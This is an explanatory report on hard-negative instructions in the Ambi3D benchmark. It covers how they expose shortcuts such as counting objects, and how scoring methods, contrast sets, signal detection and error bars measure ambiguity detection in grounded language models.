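# Hard-Negative Instructions as a Test for Shortcut Learning in Grounded Language Benchmarks

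## What is a hard-negative instruction?

A hard-negative instruction looks ambiguous but has only one meaning in its physical setting. For example, "Dust the chair by the window" is a hard negative if the room has several chairs but only one is by the window. The term appears in research on AI systems that act on everyday language in physical surroundings, especially household robots. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for part of Ambi3D, a benchmark of about 22,000 instructions for 703 scanned indoor scenes. A model receives a scene and an instruction and must decide whether the instruction is ambiguous. The hard negatives are meant to expose models that rely on a shortcut, such as counting the chairs, instead of working out which chair the speaker means.

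### One room, four chairs

Instructions like these are grounded language, which means that their meaning depends on a scene, such as an image, a scanned room or a robot's surroundings. For example, a room might contain a sofa, a table, a window and four chairs. One chair is by the window, two are near the table and one is in a corner. "Chair" names a category of object, and each of the four chairs is an instance of it. In "the chair by the window", the words "by the window" are the qualifier, which narrows the category. The referent is the object that the whole expression picks out, in this case the chair by the window. The other three chairs are distractors, which are other objects in the same category as the referent.

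The idea behind all this is older than the benchmarks. Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, wanted a computer program to produce phrases such as "the black dog" that a listener could follow, so they needed an exact test of when a phrase succeeds. Call the referent r, and let C, the contrast set, be everything else the listener is attending to. A set of properties L distinguishes r if two conditions hold:

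- every property in L is true of r;
- for every object c in C, at least one property in L is false of c. That property "rules out" c.

In the example room, the property "chair" rules out the sofa and the table, and "by the window" rules out the three other chairs. Together they rule out everything in the contrast set, so the phrase succeeds. Now suppose the speaker says "the chair near the table" and means the left-hand one. "Chair" again rules out the sofa and the table, and "near the table" rules out the window chair and the corner chair, but the right-hand table chair also fits the description, so the second condition fails.

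For Dale and Reiter, every object in the contrast set is a potential distractor, including the sofa. The narrower sense, which covers only objects in the same category as the target, follows *ReferIt3D*, for which Achlioptas, Abdelreheem and colleagues collected descriptions of objects in scanned rooms, such as "the chair closest to the door". The narrower sense is more useful here because a second chair makes "the chair" ambiguous, while a sofa does not.

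The wording of an instruction does not by itself determine whether the instruction is ambiguous. In a room with four chairs, "dust the chair" is ambiguous, but it becomes clear if three of them are removed. Moving a second chair to the window makes "dust the chair by the window" ambiguous. This differs from the ambiguity of a word like "bank", which has two meanings in any room. Ding and colleagues therefore treat ambiguity as a property of the instruction and the scene together.

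Dale and Reiter also require that the listener know, or easily perceive, that the first two conditions hold. Asking for the magenta plug doesn't help if the listener cannot tell magenta from maroon. A description can therefore fit only one object in the room and still fail a particular listener, whether that listener is a person or a model with a poor view of the window.

### What Ambi3D counts as ambiguous

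Ambi3D defines an instruction as ambiguous if missing information or vague wording would force a robot either to make a risky guess or to ask a question before it could finish the job safely. An instruction is clear only if it refers to one object, or to one fixed set of objects, and its verb has no conflicting readings. "Dust the two chairs near the table" would count as clear because the set is fixed. The prompt that Ding and colleagues gave the tested models also counts the vaguer "clean the room" as clear, because the various ways of cleaning a room do not conflict.

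They distinguish four types of ambiguity. The first three concern the referent.

- **Instance:** the speaker gives only the category and the scene holds several instances, as with "dust the chair" in the example room.
- **Attribute:** the speaker uses a subjective or relative adjective that could fit more than one object. In a room with several couches, "Please move the comfortable couch closer to the wall" is ambiguous. So is "the large chair", whereas "the largest chair" normally is not.
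- **Spatial:** the phrase depends on where the observer stands, as "to the left of the table" does, or the relation is loose enough for several objects to satisfy it.
- **Action:** the object is clear and the verb is not. "Adjust the pillow on the bed" might mean fluffing the pillow, straightening it or moving it aside.

The line between vague and ambiguous instructions seems to be partly a matter of judgement. "Please open the kitchen cabinets" was published as an example of instance ambiguity because it doesn't specify which cabinets. Many people would take it to mean all of them, which is a fixed set and so would be clear under the same definition. Verbs raise a similar problem. To generate instructions with action ambiguity, Ding and colleagues prompted a language model with samples that include "Clean the desk", yet the prompt for the models under test treats "clean the table" as acceptably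 vague. Human annotators made the final decision on every label, so this inconsistency may not have affected the data.

Hard-negative instructions are usually not ambiguous, because looking at the room can resolve the doubt they raise about the object. They also need a clear verb. "Adjust the chair by the window" leaves no doubt about the chair, but it would still count as ambiguous because "adjust" doesn't specify what to do with it.

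Context outside the words can also narrow down what an instruction refers to. If the speaker is pointing at the corner chair, "dust the chair" is probably clear enough. Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) avoided this complication in *RAcQUEt*, a set of ambiguous questions about photographs, by leaving out questions for which one candidate stood out much more than the rest. Jang and Kim's *AQuA* (2026) instead grades ambiguity in levels, with a separate low level for questions that use "it" or "this" when the referent is obvious from context. Ambi3D labels instructions only as ambiguous or unambiguous.

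### Four cases

With the room and the definition in place, four instructions cover the combinations that matter.

| Instruction | Objects of that category in the room | Qualifier | Objects that fit the whole description | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dust the sofa" | 1 | none | 1 | clear |
| "Dust the chair by the window" | 4 | "by the window" | 1 | clear |
| "Dust the chair" | 4 | none | 4 | ambiguous |
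| "Dust the chair near the table" | 4 | "near the table" | 2 | ambiguous |

The label follows the fourth column. The number of chairs does not give it away, and neither does the presence of a qualifier.

"Dust the sofa" looks clear and is clear, while "Dust the chair" is visibly ambiguous, largely because a singular noun with "the" presupposes that there is just one such thing to talk about. People notice when there is more than one. Testoni and colleagues asked four people 25 questions each, such as "What color is the bus?" for a picture with several buses. In 91% of the 100 answers, the person either asked which one was meant or described more than one.

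"Dust the chair by the window" is a hard-negative instruction. Ding and colleagues give the example "Please give me the teal storage box on the cabinet", for a scene with several storage boxes. The colour and location together identify the box. If there were also a teal box on the floor, it would be a hard distractor, meaning that it fits part of the description but not all of it. A model that ignored everything after "teal" could choose that box by mistake.

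Such descriptions are mostly clear to people, judging by the game Achlioptas and colleagues used to collect their natural descriptions. One player described a marked object, and a second player had to pick it out from others of its class in the same scanned room. The second player chose correctly 92.2% of the time. Extra distractors seem to make the task slightly harder for people too, as accuracy was 94.7% with one or two distractors and 90.0% with more than two, as in the example room. Some of the misses presumably reflect poor descriptions, since the speakers were ordinary players and nobody had checked their wording first.

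"Dust the chair near the table" is the reverse of the hard negative: it is qualified but ambiguous. It has the same grammar as the example next to it in this report's table and sounds just as precise, but it fits two chairs. Ambi3D contains a nearly identical sentence, "Move the chair near the table", labelled as spatially ambiguous because several chairs in that scene count as near the table. "Near the table" could also mean where the chair should go, an ambiguity that the published explanation omits. The lay summary of *AmbiRefer3D*, a separate dataset of unclear descriptions and clarifying dialogues, introduces the problem with the same phrase: "the chair near the table" may not be enough in a room with several similar chairs.

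A test needs both clear and unclear instructions with qualifiers. If every instruction with a qualifier were clear, a model could answer "clear" whenever it detected a qualifier, without using information about the room.

### Why "hard" and why "negative"

A hard-negative instruction is an unambiguous instruction that is easy to mistake for an ambiguous one. The name comes from classification, where a model that looks for ambiguity treats ambiguous instructions as positives and unambiguous ones as negatives. "Negative" does not refer to prohibitions such as "don't dust the chair", and "hard" means easy to misclassify, not difficult for the robot to carry out.

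Engineers who built object detectors used the phrase "hard negative" long before anyone applied it to instructions. A pedestrian detector, for example, has to separate image regions that show a pedestrian from regions that show only background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) describes the standard method, hard negative mining, in which engineers train the detector on all the object examples and a small random sample of background, run it, add the background regions it wrongly reports as objects to the training set, and train it again.

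The phrase then took on a somewhat different sense in work that matches images with captions. Faghri, Fleet and colleagues (2017), in *VSE++*, trained a model to give each image i and caption c a similarity score s(i, c), which should be high when the two belong together. For an image i with the true caption c, the hardest negative is the wrong caption with the highest score:

c′ = argmax s(i, d), taken over all captions d other than c.

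Their training method penalises the model only for that one caption, whereas earlier methods added up the penalties for all the wrong ones. To save computation, they searched for it only within each small batch of training data.

In more recent work on captions, researchers write the hard negatives on purpose. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, start from a true caption, "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room", and change one word, replacing "sofa" with "chair". They make sure the new word names nothing in the recorded description of the image. *HNC* (2026) describes such a false caption as "minimally contradictory" to the image.

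In Ambi3D, a hard-negative instruction describes something that really is in the room, and the model should accept it as clear. Readers who know the term from captions are likely to reverse its meaning, because a hard-negative caption is false of the picture and the model should reject it. In the example room, "Dust the chair by the window" is a hard-negative instruction, while "There is a sofa by the window" would be a hard-negative caption if the sofa stood against another wall.

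*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) uses the term in a similar way to Ambi3D. It studies when a chat system should ask the user what a query means, and it calls queries hard negatives if they look ambiguous to a language model but the conversation makes their meaning clear. For example, a user who has been discussing several products might ask, "Which one has the best battery life?" The words "which one" seem to lack a referent, but the user wants a comparison of all the products.

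These uses also differ in what makes a negative "hard", which matters for reading scores later on. For the object detectors and for Faghri and colleagues, a negative counts as hard because a particular model got it wrong or nearly did. Similarly, some of the chat queries in *A Small Model Asks Better* are called hard negatives because a language model produced them as examples of ambiguity, but they turned out to be clear. In Ambi3D, human experts wrote the hard negatives to look ambiguous, so "hard" there reflects what the writers expected to mislead a model, and that expectation may be wrong for any given model.

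Mistakes in either direction are bad for the user. A robot that takes an ambiguous instruction for a clear one acts on a guess. Ding and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who asks for "the vial" from a tray that holds both a harmless extract and a lethal anaesthetic. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which the robot calls a clear instruction ambiguous or asks "Which chair?" when only one stands by the window. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) also counts such needless questions as a fault, and a user who has to answer them all day may well stop using the robot.

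## Why does an instruction that only looks ambiguous reveal a shortcut?

A model can judge many household instructions correctly without working out which object the speaker means. In the example room, with its one sofa and four chairs, "dust the sofa" is clear and "dust the chair" is ambiguous. A model could get both right by following the count rule, which treats an instruction as ambiguous if the scene holds more than one object of the named category. The rule fails on "dust the chair by the window", which is clear despite the four chairs.

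Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule like this a shortcut because it does well on a benchmark's usual items but fails when conditions change, even though the task is the same. In one of their examples, laboratory rats learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, though they appeared to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly. Once the researchers controlled for smell, the rats could no longer do it.

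### Why ordinary accuracy can't settle the question

In a small artificial example, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape. It had learned to use position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

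As long as the test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures, all of these rules give the same answers, and adding more pictures of that kind doesn't distinguish them. If a cue disagrees with the right answer on a share e of the test items, a model that always follows the cue scores 1 − e. When e is 2%, that model scores 98%, which could easily beat a model that looks for the chair by the window but sometimes fails to see it.

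Benchmarks that combine pictures and language have had this problem for years. According to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), early models answered "yes" to most yes/no questions about pictures because that maximised their accuracy on the training set. Researchers responded with VQA-CP, which changes the common answers between training and test. If 80% of the training questions about bananas had the answer "yellow", only 20% of the test questions would. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes keyword shortcuts, which are closer to the count rule. A model using one goes straight from a noun or a colour to a likely answer and ignores words about location.

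More capable models can still score well on questions about images without seeing the images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given only the text, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images. The score presumably reflects some real knowledge of the subject, but it isn't evidence of vision. The wording of the questions can also reveal the answers, as *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found for several sets of unanswerable questions.

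We can detect a shortcut by testing a model on items where the cue and the right answer disagree. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People see a cat, but standard image networks answered "elephant", so they must have been relying on texture. A hard-negative instruction creates the same kind of conflict. A model that relies on the number of chairs would answer "ambiguous", while one that uses the full description would answer "clear", so the model's answer is evidence of which one it used.

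### Six strategies and four instructions

How much evidence it provides depends on what other strategies the model might be using. The table below applies six simple strategies to the four instructions from the example room. Real models are more complicated, but the table shows which test items distinguish the strategies.

| Strategy | "Dust the sofa" (clear) | "Dust the chair by the window" (clear, hard negative) | "Dust the chair" (ambiguous) | "Dust the chair near the table" (ambiguous) |
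|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act: treat everything as clear | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Always ask: treat everything as ambiguous | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Count rule: ambiguous if there are several such objects | right | wrong | right | right |
| Qualifier rule: clear if there is a qualifier, otherwise ambiguous | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Combined rule: clear if there is only one such object or a qualifier | right | right | right | wrong |
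| Referent check: clear if exactly one object fits the whole description | right | right | right | right |

Only the count rule and always asking fail on the hard negative. "Dust the sofa" already exposes a model that always asks, so the hard negative is needed only to catch the count rule.

A robot that never asks for clarification gets every hard negative right, so a high score on hard negatives means very little without a score on ambiguous instructions. Some of those ambiguous instructions need a qualifier, because the combined rule gets "dust the chair" right and only "dust the chair near the table" exposes it. The combined rule is probably the most worrying of the shortcuts, because a model could easily learn it from a training set with plenty of hard negatives and few ambiguous instructions that have a qualifier.

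The next table turns this into scores on three tests of 100 instructions each.

| Strategy | 50 plainly clear, 50 plainly ambiguous | 25 plainly clear, 25 hard negatives, 50 plainly ambiguous | 25 of each of the four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always ask | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Count rule | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Qualifier rule | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Combined rule | 100% | 100% | 75% |
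| Referent check | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The count rule gets a perfect score on a test with no hard negatives. Replacing half of the clear instructions with hard negatives lowers its score to 75% overall and 0% on the hard negatives. The overall score is weak evidence of a shortcut, since a decent model that makes scattered mistakes could also score 75%. The qualifier rule scores 75% on this test too, but all of its mistakes are on instructions like "dust the sofa". Hard negatives affect the overall score less when they make up a smaller share of the test. If they made up 5%, the count rule would score 95%.

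The combined rule still gets a perfect score on the test with hard negatives, so adding them rules out one shortcut but not this one. Only the test that also includes the reverse case, instructions that are qualified but ambiguous, distinguishes the combined rule from a real check of the referent.

A benchmark should therefore report at least the accuracy for each case separately. The gap in accuracy between ordinary clear instructions and hard negatives is also useful. Suppose two models both get 70% of the hard negatives right. One gets 95% of the ordinary clear instructions right, so something about the hard negatives is causing it trouble. The other also gets 70% of the ordinary ones right, so it may just ask needless questions at random. Ambi3D's published results give a single accuracy for all clear instructions, so readers can't calculate this gap from them.

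The gap needs as much caution as the score. A model that always acts shows no gap, and one that follows the qualifier rule shows a reversed gap, scoring 0% on ordinary clear instructions and 100% on hard negatives. Hard negatives also show the model more objects and use longer sentences, so a gap alone doesn't establish that the count rule caused it.

### Changing one detail at a time

A model could still use shortcuts on the test with all four cases. For example, it might learn that "by the window" usually goes with clear instructions and "near the table" with ambiguous ones. The best defence is to keep nearly everything about an item the same and change only the detail that decides the answer.

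Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A dataset's creators slightly edit items from its test set, usually so that the right answer changes. The edited versions of each item form a contrast set around the original. Contrast consistency is the percentage of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. Gardner and colleagues advise against using a model to choose the edits, because the items would reflect that model's particular weaknesses. They estimate that, for many datasets, one person can produce 1,000 items in about a week.

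They tried this on ten datasets. One was NLVR2, in which a model reads a sentence about two photographs and decides whether it is true. The edits changed the sentence, for example from "two dogs" to "three dogs", or replaced one of the photographs. The model LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items, and it got every item right in 30.1% of the sets. Most of the drop from 61.1% to 30.1% comes from the stricter marking. A typical set has three items, and a model that answered each one independently, with 76.4% accuracy on original items and 61.1% on edited ones, would complete about 28% of the sets.

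A grammar parser gave clearer evidence of a shortcut when it had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. If the two results were independent, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. When it got one right, it was more likely to get the other wrong, as one would expect if it tended to give the same answer to both. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser relied mainly on the words before the phrase and hardly ever changed its answer because of the words in the phrase.

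The edited items might just be harder or badly written. To check, the researchers tested one another on four of the datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. Their accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited items, while the models' fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same datasets. So difficulty may explain part of the models' drop, but probably not most of it.

The obvious contrast for hard negatives is between "dust the chair by the window" and "dust the chair near the table" in the same room. Both instructions have a qualifier, and the room has four chairs. A rule that looks only at the number of chairs and the presence of a qualifier must give the same answer to both, but the correct answers differ, so it gets exactly one right. All five shortcuts in the table score 0% on pair accuracy, which is the share of such pairs in which the model gets both instructions right.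 A model that flips a fair coin for each instruction scores 25%, and a biased coin does worse than a fair one.

Other pairings are much weaker tests. The count rule gets both "dust the sofa" and "dust the chair" right, and the combined rule gets both "dust the chair by the window" and "dust the chair" right. High pair accuracy may therefore not rule out the combined rule, depending on which pairs the benchmark's designers chose.

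The designers could also keep the words the same and change the room, for example by moving a second chair to the window. A model that has memorised which phrases tend to be clear will then fail. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) do something similar with written descriptions in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. They ask whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Because the tool is the same both times, a model must consider the state of the room as well as what a humidifier does.

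Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A contrast set can show that a model lacks the right rule, but passing a few edits doesn't prove the model has it, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Does strict scoring understate what models can do?

Marking a whole set as wrong because of one mistake is harsh, and some researchers think that it gives a misleading picture. Most of the argument has been about Winoground, a test of matching photographs with captions that Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, introduced. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions made of the same words in a different order. In one example, the first caption puts a tree in a shopping cart and the second puts the cart in the tree. The model gives each combination of photograph and caption a similarity score. Thrush and colleagues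 then calculate three results:

- **Text score:** each photograph must score higher with its own caption than with the other caption.
- **Image score:** each caption must score higher with its own photograph than with the other photograph.
- **Group score:** the example must pass both of these tests.

The original study marked whole examples because earlier work on paired sentences had found that marking each sentence separately overestimates what models can do. With random scores, a model passes the text test and the image test 25% of the time each. It passes the group test 16.67% of the time, because the two correct combinations must be the top two of four, and there are six equally likely top pairs. Human raters had a group score of 85.5%. Every model in the study scored below chance on the group test, and the best reached 14.5%.

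A result below chance is odd, because a model that knew nothing should be at chance. These invented scores show how it can happen:

| | "the tree is in the shopping cart" | "the shopping cart is in the tree" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a tree in a cart | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Photograph of a cart in a tree | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Each photograph scores higher with its own caption, so the example passes the text test. But the second caption scores 0.29 with the wrong photograph and 0.26 with the right one, so the example fails the image test and therefore the group test. The first photograph scores higher with both captions, perhaps for reasons unrelated to trees or carts.

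*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that the group score systematically understates ability for this reason, and proposes comparing totals instead. In the example, the correct matching adds up to 0.31 + 0.26 = 0.57 and the swapped matching to 0.29 + 0.24 = 0.53, so the model has matched the captions correctly. By this measure, GPT-4.1 rises from 69.75% to 91.38% on Winoground, and SigLIP-B16, a much smaller model, rises from 10.25% to 67%. The paper also points out that a model can pass the original group test if it first picks the matching with the higher total and then trains on it.

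These gains are partly due to lower demands. There are only two ways to match two captions with two photographs, so chance is now 50%. If each score is rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 100, GPT-4.1 rises from about 64 to 83, and SigLIP-B16 from slightly below 0 to 34. That still suggests some hidden ability, but much less than the raw scores do. Zhu and colleagues say that GPT-4.1 has passed human performance, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the new method relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two photographs. The human raters saw one photograph and one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues suspected that people would do much better if they could see all four together. On the rescaled measure, the human group score is also about 83.

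Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, looked more closely at the source of the failures. They removed the part of each photograph's numerical representation that it shares with the average of the two captions. They prove that this can't change which caption scores higher for a photograph, and that it makes the group score equal to the original text score. The group score of CLIP, an older model still common in this research, rose from 9% to 31%. In about 60% of the examples where CLIP had failed the image test, the correct matching already had the higher total before the adjustment.

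Both sides seem to have a point. The strict score made CLIP look worse than random guessing, though it was slightly better. But its text score of 31% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and in the other 69% of examples it matched at least one photograph with the wrong caption. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses the stricter measure, the group score, as its main result.

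A model can rank a pair of instructions correctly and still fail the pair. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that "the chair by the window" is ambiguous and a 30% chance that "the chair near the table" is. If it asks a question only above 50%, it will treat both as clear. Requiring both answers to be correct seems right for judging a robot as it stands, since a user gives one instruction at a time and the robot never sees the other half of the pair. The ranking is more informative for diagnosing the model, because it shows that the model can tell the instructions apart and needs a lower threshold for asking.

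### Separating discrimination from bias

Many models return only an answer, without a probability, so researchers can't look at the ranking directly. They can still estimate how well a model tells two kinds of item apart by using signal detection theory. It needs two rates. The hit rate H is the share of ambiguous instructions that the model calls ambiguous, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of clear instructions that it calls ambiguous. Then

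d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that calls everything ambiguous has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, so its d′ is 0, and the same is true of a model that calls everything clear. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asks models whether two photographs show the same animal, gives a rough scale: a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy on a balanced test, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%.

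A second quantity, the criterion, measures the bias towards one answer:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here a negative value means that the model leans towards "ambiguous" and a positive value means that it leans towards "clear".

*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from a yes/no task about video. Qwen2.5-72B was right on 57% of the items with the answer "yes" and 63% of those with the answer "no". Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 83% and 33%. Their overall accuracies were close, at 60% and 58%. They were equally good at telling the two kinds of video apart (d′ was 0.51 for both), but Gemini was much more biased toward "yes" (its criterion was −0.70, compared with 0.08 for Qwen).

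With hard negatives, d′ depends on which instructions go into the hit and false-alarm rates. On the test with 25 instructions of each kind, the count rule has 25 hits out of 25 and no false alarms among the instructions without a qualifier, but 25 hits and 25 false alarms among those with one. The formula for d′ gives no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of items. With that correction, d′ is about 4.1 for the instructions without a qualifier and 0 for those with one. The combined rule gets the same two d′ values. But if a researcher compared the hard negatives with "dust the chair" instead of "dust the chair near the table", the combined rule would get 4.1 on that comparison too and look excellent.

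d′ is also hard to interpret when one of the rates is close to its limit. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), all the models had hit rates near 100%, so the differences in d′ reflected only their false alarms. The same would happen with a robot that caught almost every ambiguous instruction. Its d′ would then say little beyond how often it asked needless questions.

It is useful to distinguish the two quantities because they seem to need different repairs. Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models on whether an action was worth taking. Within a family, larger models were generally better at telling good actions from bad ones, but the bias towards acting or holding back didn't depend on size in the same way. Two 24-billion-parameter versions of Mistral-Small had opposite biases. Further training also shifted the bias of four models without a significant change in how well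 they discriminated. If a household robot fails on hard negatives because it is too ready to ask, a similar adjustment might fix it. If it can't tell which chair is by the window, making it less ready to ask would only replace needless questions with wrong guesses.

### How many items are enough?

All of these scores come from a limited number of instructions, and hard negatives are often a small part of a benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty. If a model gets a share s of n independent items right, the standard error is

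SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At 70% accuracy, this comes to about 9 points either way with 100 items and 3 points with 1,000. With 25 hard negatives, as in the examples above, it is 18 points. Pair accuracy has the further drawback that 100 instructions make only 50 pairs.

A gap between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If a model gets 80% of 100 ordinary clear instructions right and 70% of 100 hard negatives, the difference is 10 points, give or take 12. That isn't enough to show that the model does worse on hard negatives.

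The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but instructions about the same room are not. If a model has a poor view of one room, it may get most of the instructions for that room wrong. Ambi3D's test set has 2,131 instructions but only 54 scenes, or about 39 per scene. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage. An effect of that size would turn 3 points into 9.

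For small sets, even the basic formula is too optimistic. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely at extreme scores. If a model gets none of 25 hard negatives right, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the result were certain. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0% to about 13%. That range is low enough to show that the model is failing on hard negatives, but not to show that it fails on every one.

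## How are hard-negative instructions written and checked?

Writing a hard negative means matching a description to a scene. A writer can start from a real room and look for a description that picks out one of several objects of the same kind. Ding and colleagues had experts do this for Ambi3D. A program can also start from the description and place objects to fit it, as in the grid worlds gSCAN and ReaSCAN.

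### Where Ambi3D's instructions come from

Ambi3D's rooms come from *ScanNet* (2017), a dataset of 1,513 indoor scans made with cameras that record depth and colour. Each object in a scan has its own category label, so the example room would have labels for one sofa, one table, one window and four chairs. Ding and colleagues used 703 scenes and collected instructions in three ways.

| Source | Who wrote the instruction | Number | Share |
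|---|---|---|---|
| ScanQA questions | GPT-4o, from a human question and answer | 8,224 | 37.2% |
| Synthetic ambiguous commands | GPT-4o, from a list of objects | 7,522 | 34.1% |
| Hard-negative candidates | human experts | 6,335 | 28.7% |

Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues (2021) had already collected more than 41,000 human-edited question-answer pairs about 800 of the scanned scenes for *ScanQA*. GPT-4o turned some of these into commands for a robot. In one example from the prompt, the question "Is there a book on the nightstand?" becomes "Pick up the book that is on the nightstand." The prompt specifies that the command should be clear, but it includes only the question and answer, with no other information about the room. If there are two books on the nightstand, the command is ambiguous, and GPT-4o can't detect this from the prompt.

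GPT-4o also wrote the commands that were meant to be ambiguous. For instance ambiguity, the prompt supplies a category such as "cup" and the ID numbers of all the cups in the scene. GPT-4o must use only the category name, without mentioning distinguishing features such as colour, size or location, as in "Please pass me the cup." For attribute ambiguity, it must use a subjective or relative adjective, such as "nice" or "tall". It must avoid superlatives like "largest" because they would single out one object, although the prompt's own example, "Could you adjust the most beautiful painting on the wall?", contains a superlative. Spatial ambiguity requires a phrase like "to the left of" or "near", and action ambiguity requires a vague verb like "handle" with a clear object.

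The prompts for spatial, attribute and instance ambiguity list the objects but give no positions, colours or sizes. In a scene with three cups, "the cup" is almost certain to be ambiguous even without those details. But some commands could turn out to be clear, such as "Turn on the lamp to the left of the desk", because there may be only one lamp near the desk.

A bare list of objects is even less useful for writing hard negatives, because the writer has to see that only one chair is by the window. Human experts wrote all of the hard negatives, so their style may differ from GPT-4o's.

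Ding and colleagues don't say whether the colour and the location are both necessary in the published example, "the teal storage box on the cabinet". The colour alone is enough if the room has only one teal box, but the model needs the whole description if there is another teal box on the floor and a white one on the cabinet. The count rule fails in both versions, but the second is a much better test of whether a model uses every word.

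Another published example, "Please give me the new bicycle", tests for a different shortcut. Adjectives like "new" often make an instruction ambiguous, but this scene has only one bicycle, so the instruction is clear.

### What the annotators did

Instructions from all three sources went to 12 trained annotators with a background in 3D scenes. They had a manual with definitions and borderline cases, and each had to pass a test before starting. The work had three stages:

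1. A script deleted exact duplicates within a scene. People then removed instructions that were ungrammatical, nonsensical, irrelevant to the scene or too simple to be interesting.
2. Three annotators independently judged each remaining instruction while viewing the scan in MeshLab, a program for looking at 3D models. They labelled it ambiguous or unambiguous, and chose a type of ambiguity if it was ambiguous.
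3. Ding and colleagues kept the instruction only if all three annotators agreed on whether it was ambiguous. For the type, two out of three were enough, and they dropped instructions for which all three chose different types.

Requiring all three annotators to agree can remove many labeling errors. If each annotator independently gets 10% of the labels wrong, all three will be right 72.9% of the time and all three wrong 0.1% of the time. The rule would discard 27% of the instructions, and only about one in 730 of those remaining would have the wrong label. Real mistakes are probably less independent. For example, if the scan has a hole where a second chair should be, all three annotators are likely to miss the chair.

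The rule also keeps borderline instructions out of the benchmark. If a second chair stands a metre and a half from the window, and two annotators count it as "by the window" while the third doesn't, Ding and colleagues discard the instruction. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but people do give each other ambiguous instructions, and a household robot would have to handle them. Ding and colleagues don't report how many instructions they discarded or how often the annotators disagreed, so it is hard to tell how much less ambiguous the benchmark is than ordinary speech.

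They also don't say whether the annotators knew which source an instruction came from. An annotator who knew that an expert had written "the chair by the window" as a hard negative might search less carefully for a second chair. Finally, the annotators could turn the scan around and zoom in, which a model given a few frames of video can't do, so some correct labels may depend on details missing from those frames.

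### How many hard negatives are there?

The finished benchmark has 22,081 instructions, of which 11,601 are ambiguous and 10,480 are unambiguous. Of the ambiguous instructions, 5,333 have instance ambiguity, 2,302 have action ambiguity, 2,216 have attribute ambiguity and 1,750 have spatial ambiguity.

The experts supplied 6,335 of the benchmark's instructions, which Ding and colleagues call hard-negative "candidates". The annotators decided the final labels and may have found some candidates ambiguous, so the benchmark may have fewer than 6,335 hard negatives. The paper doesn't report how many the annotators confirmed as clear, but its other figures put limits on that number.

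GPT-4o wrote 7,522 commands that were meant to be ambiguous. Even if the annotators agreed about every one of them, that leaves

11,601 − 7,522 = 4,079

ambiguous instructions that must have come from the ScanQA questions or from the experts. This is 28% of the instructions from those two sources.

If all 4,079 came from ScanQA, all 6,335 of the experts' candidates are clear; if all came from the experts, only 6,335 − 4,079 = 2,256 are. So the number of confirmed hard negatives lies between 2,256 and 6,335, as long as every synthetic command was ambiguous. Each one that wasn't lowers the minimum by one, because another ambiguous instruction must have come from elsewhere. With 500 such commands, the minimum would be 1,756.

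Neither end of the range seems likely. The high end would require half of the ScanQA commands to be ambiguous and the experts to have made no mistakes. The low end would require the experts to have failed 64% of the time, while GPT-4o wrote a clear command every time without seeing the room. If both sources failed equally often, about 4,560 of the candidates would be clear. The real number may well be higher, since the experts presumably looked at the rooms.

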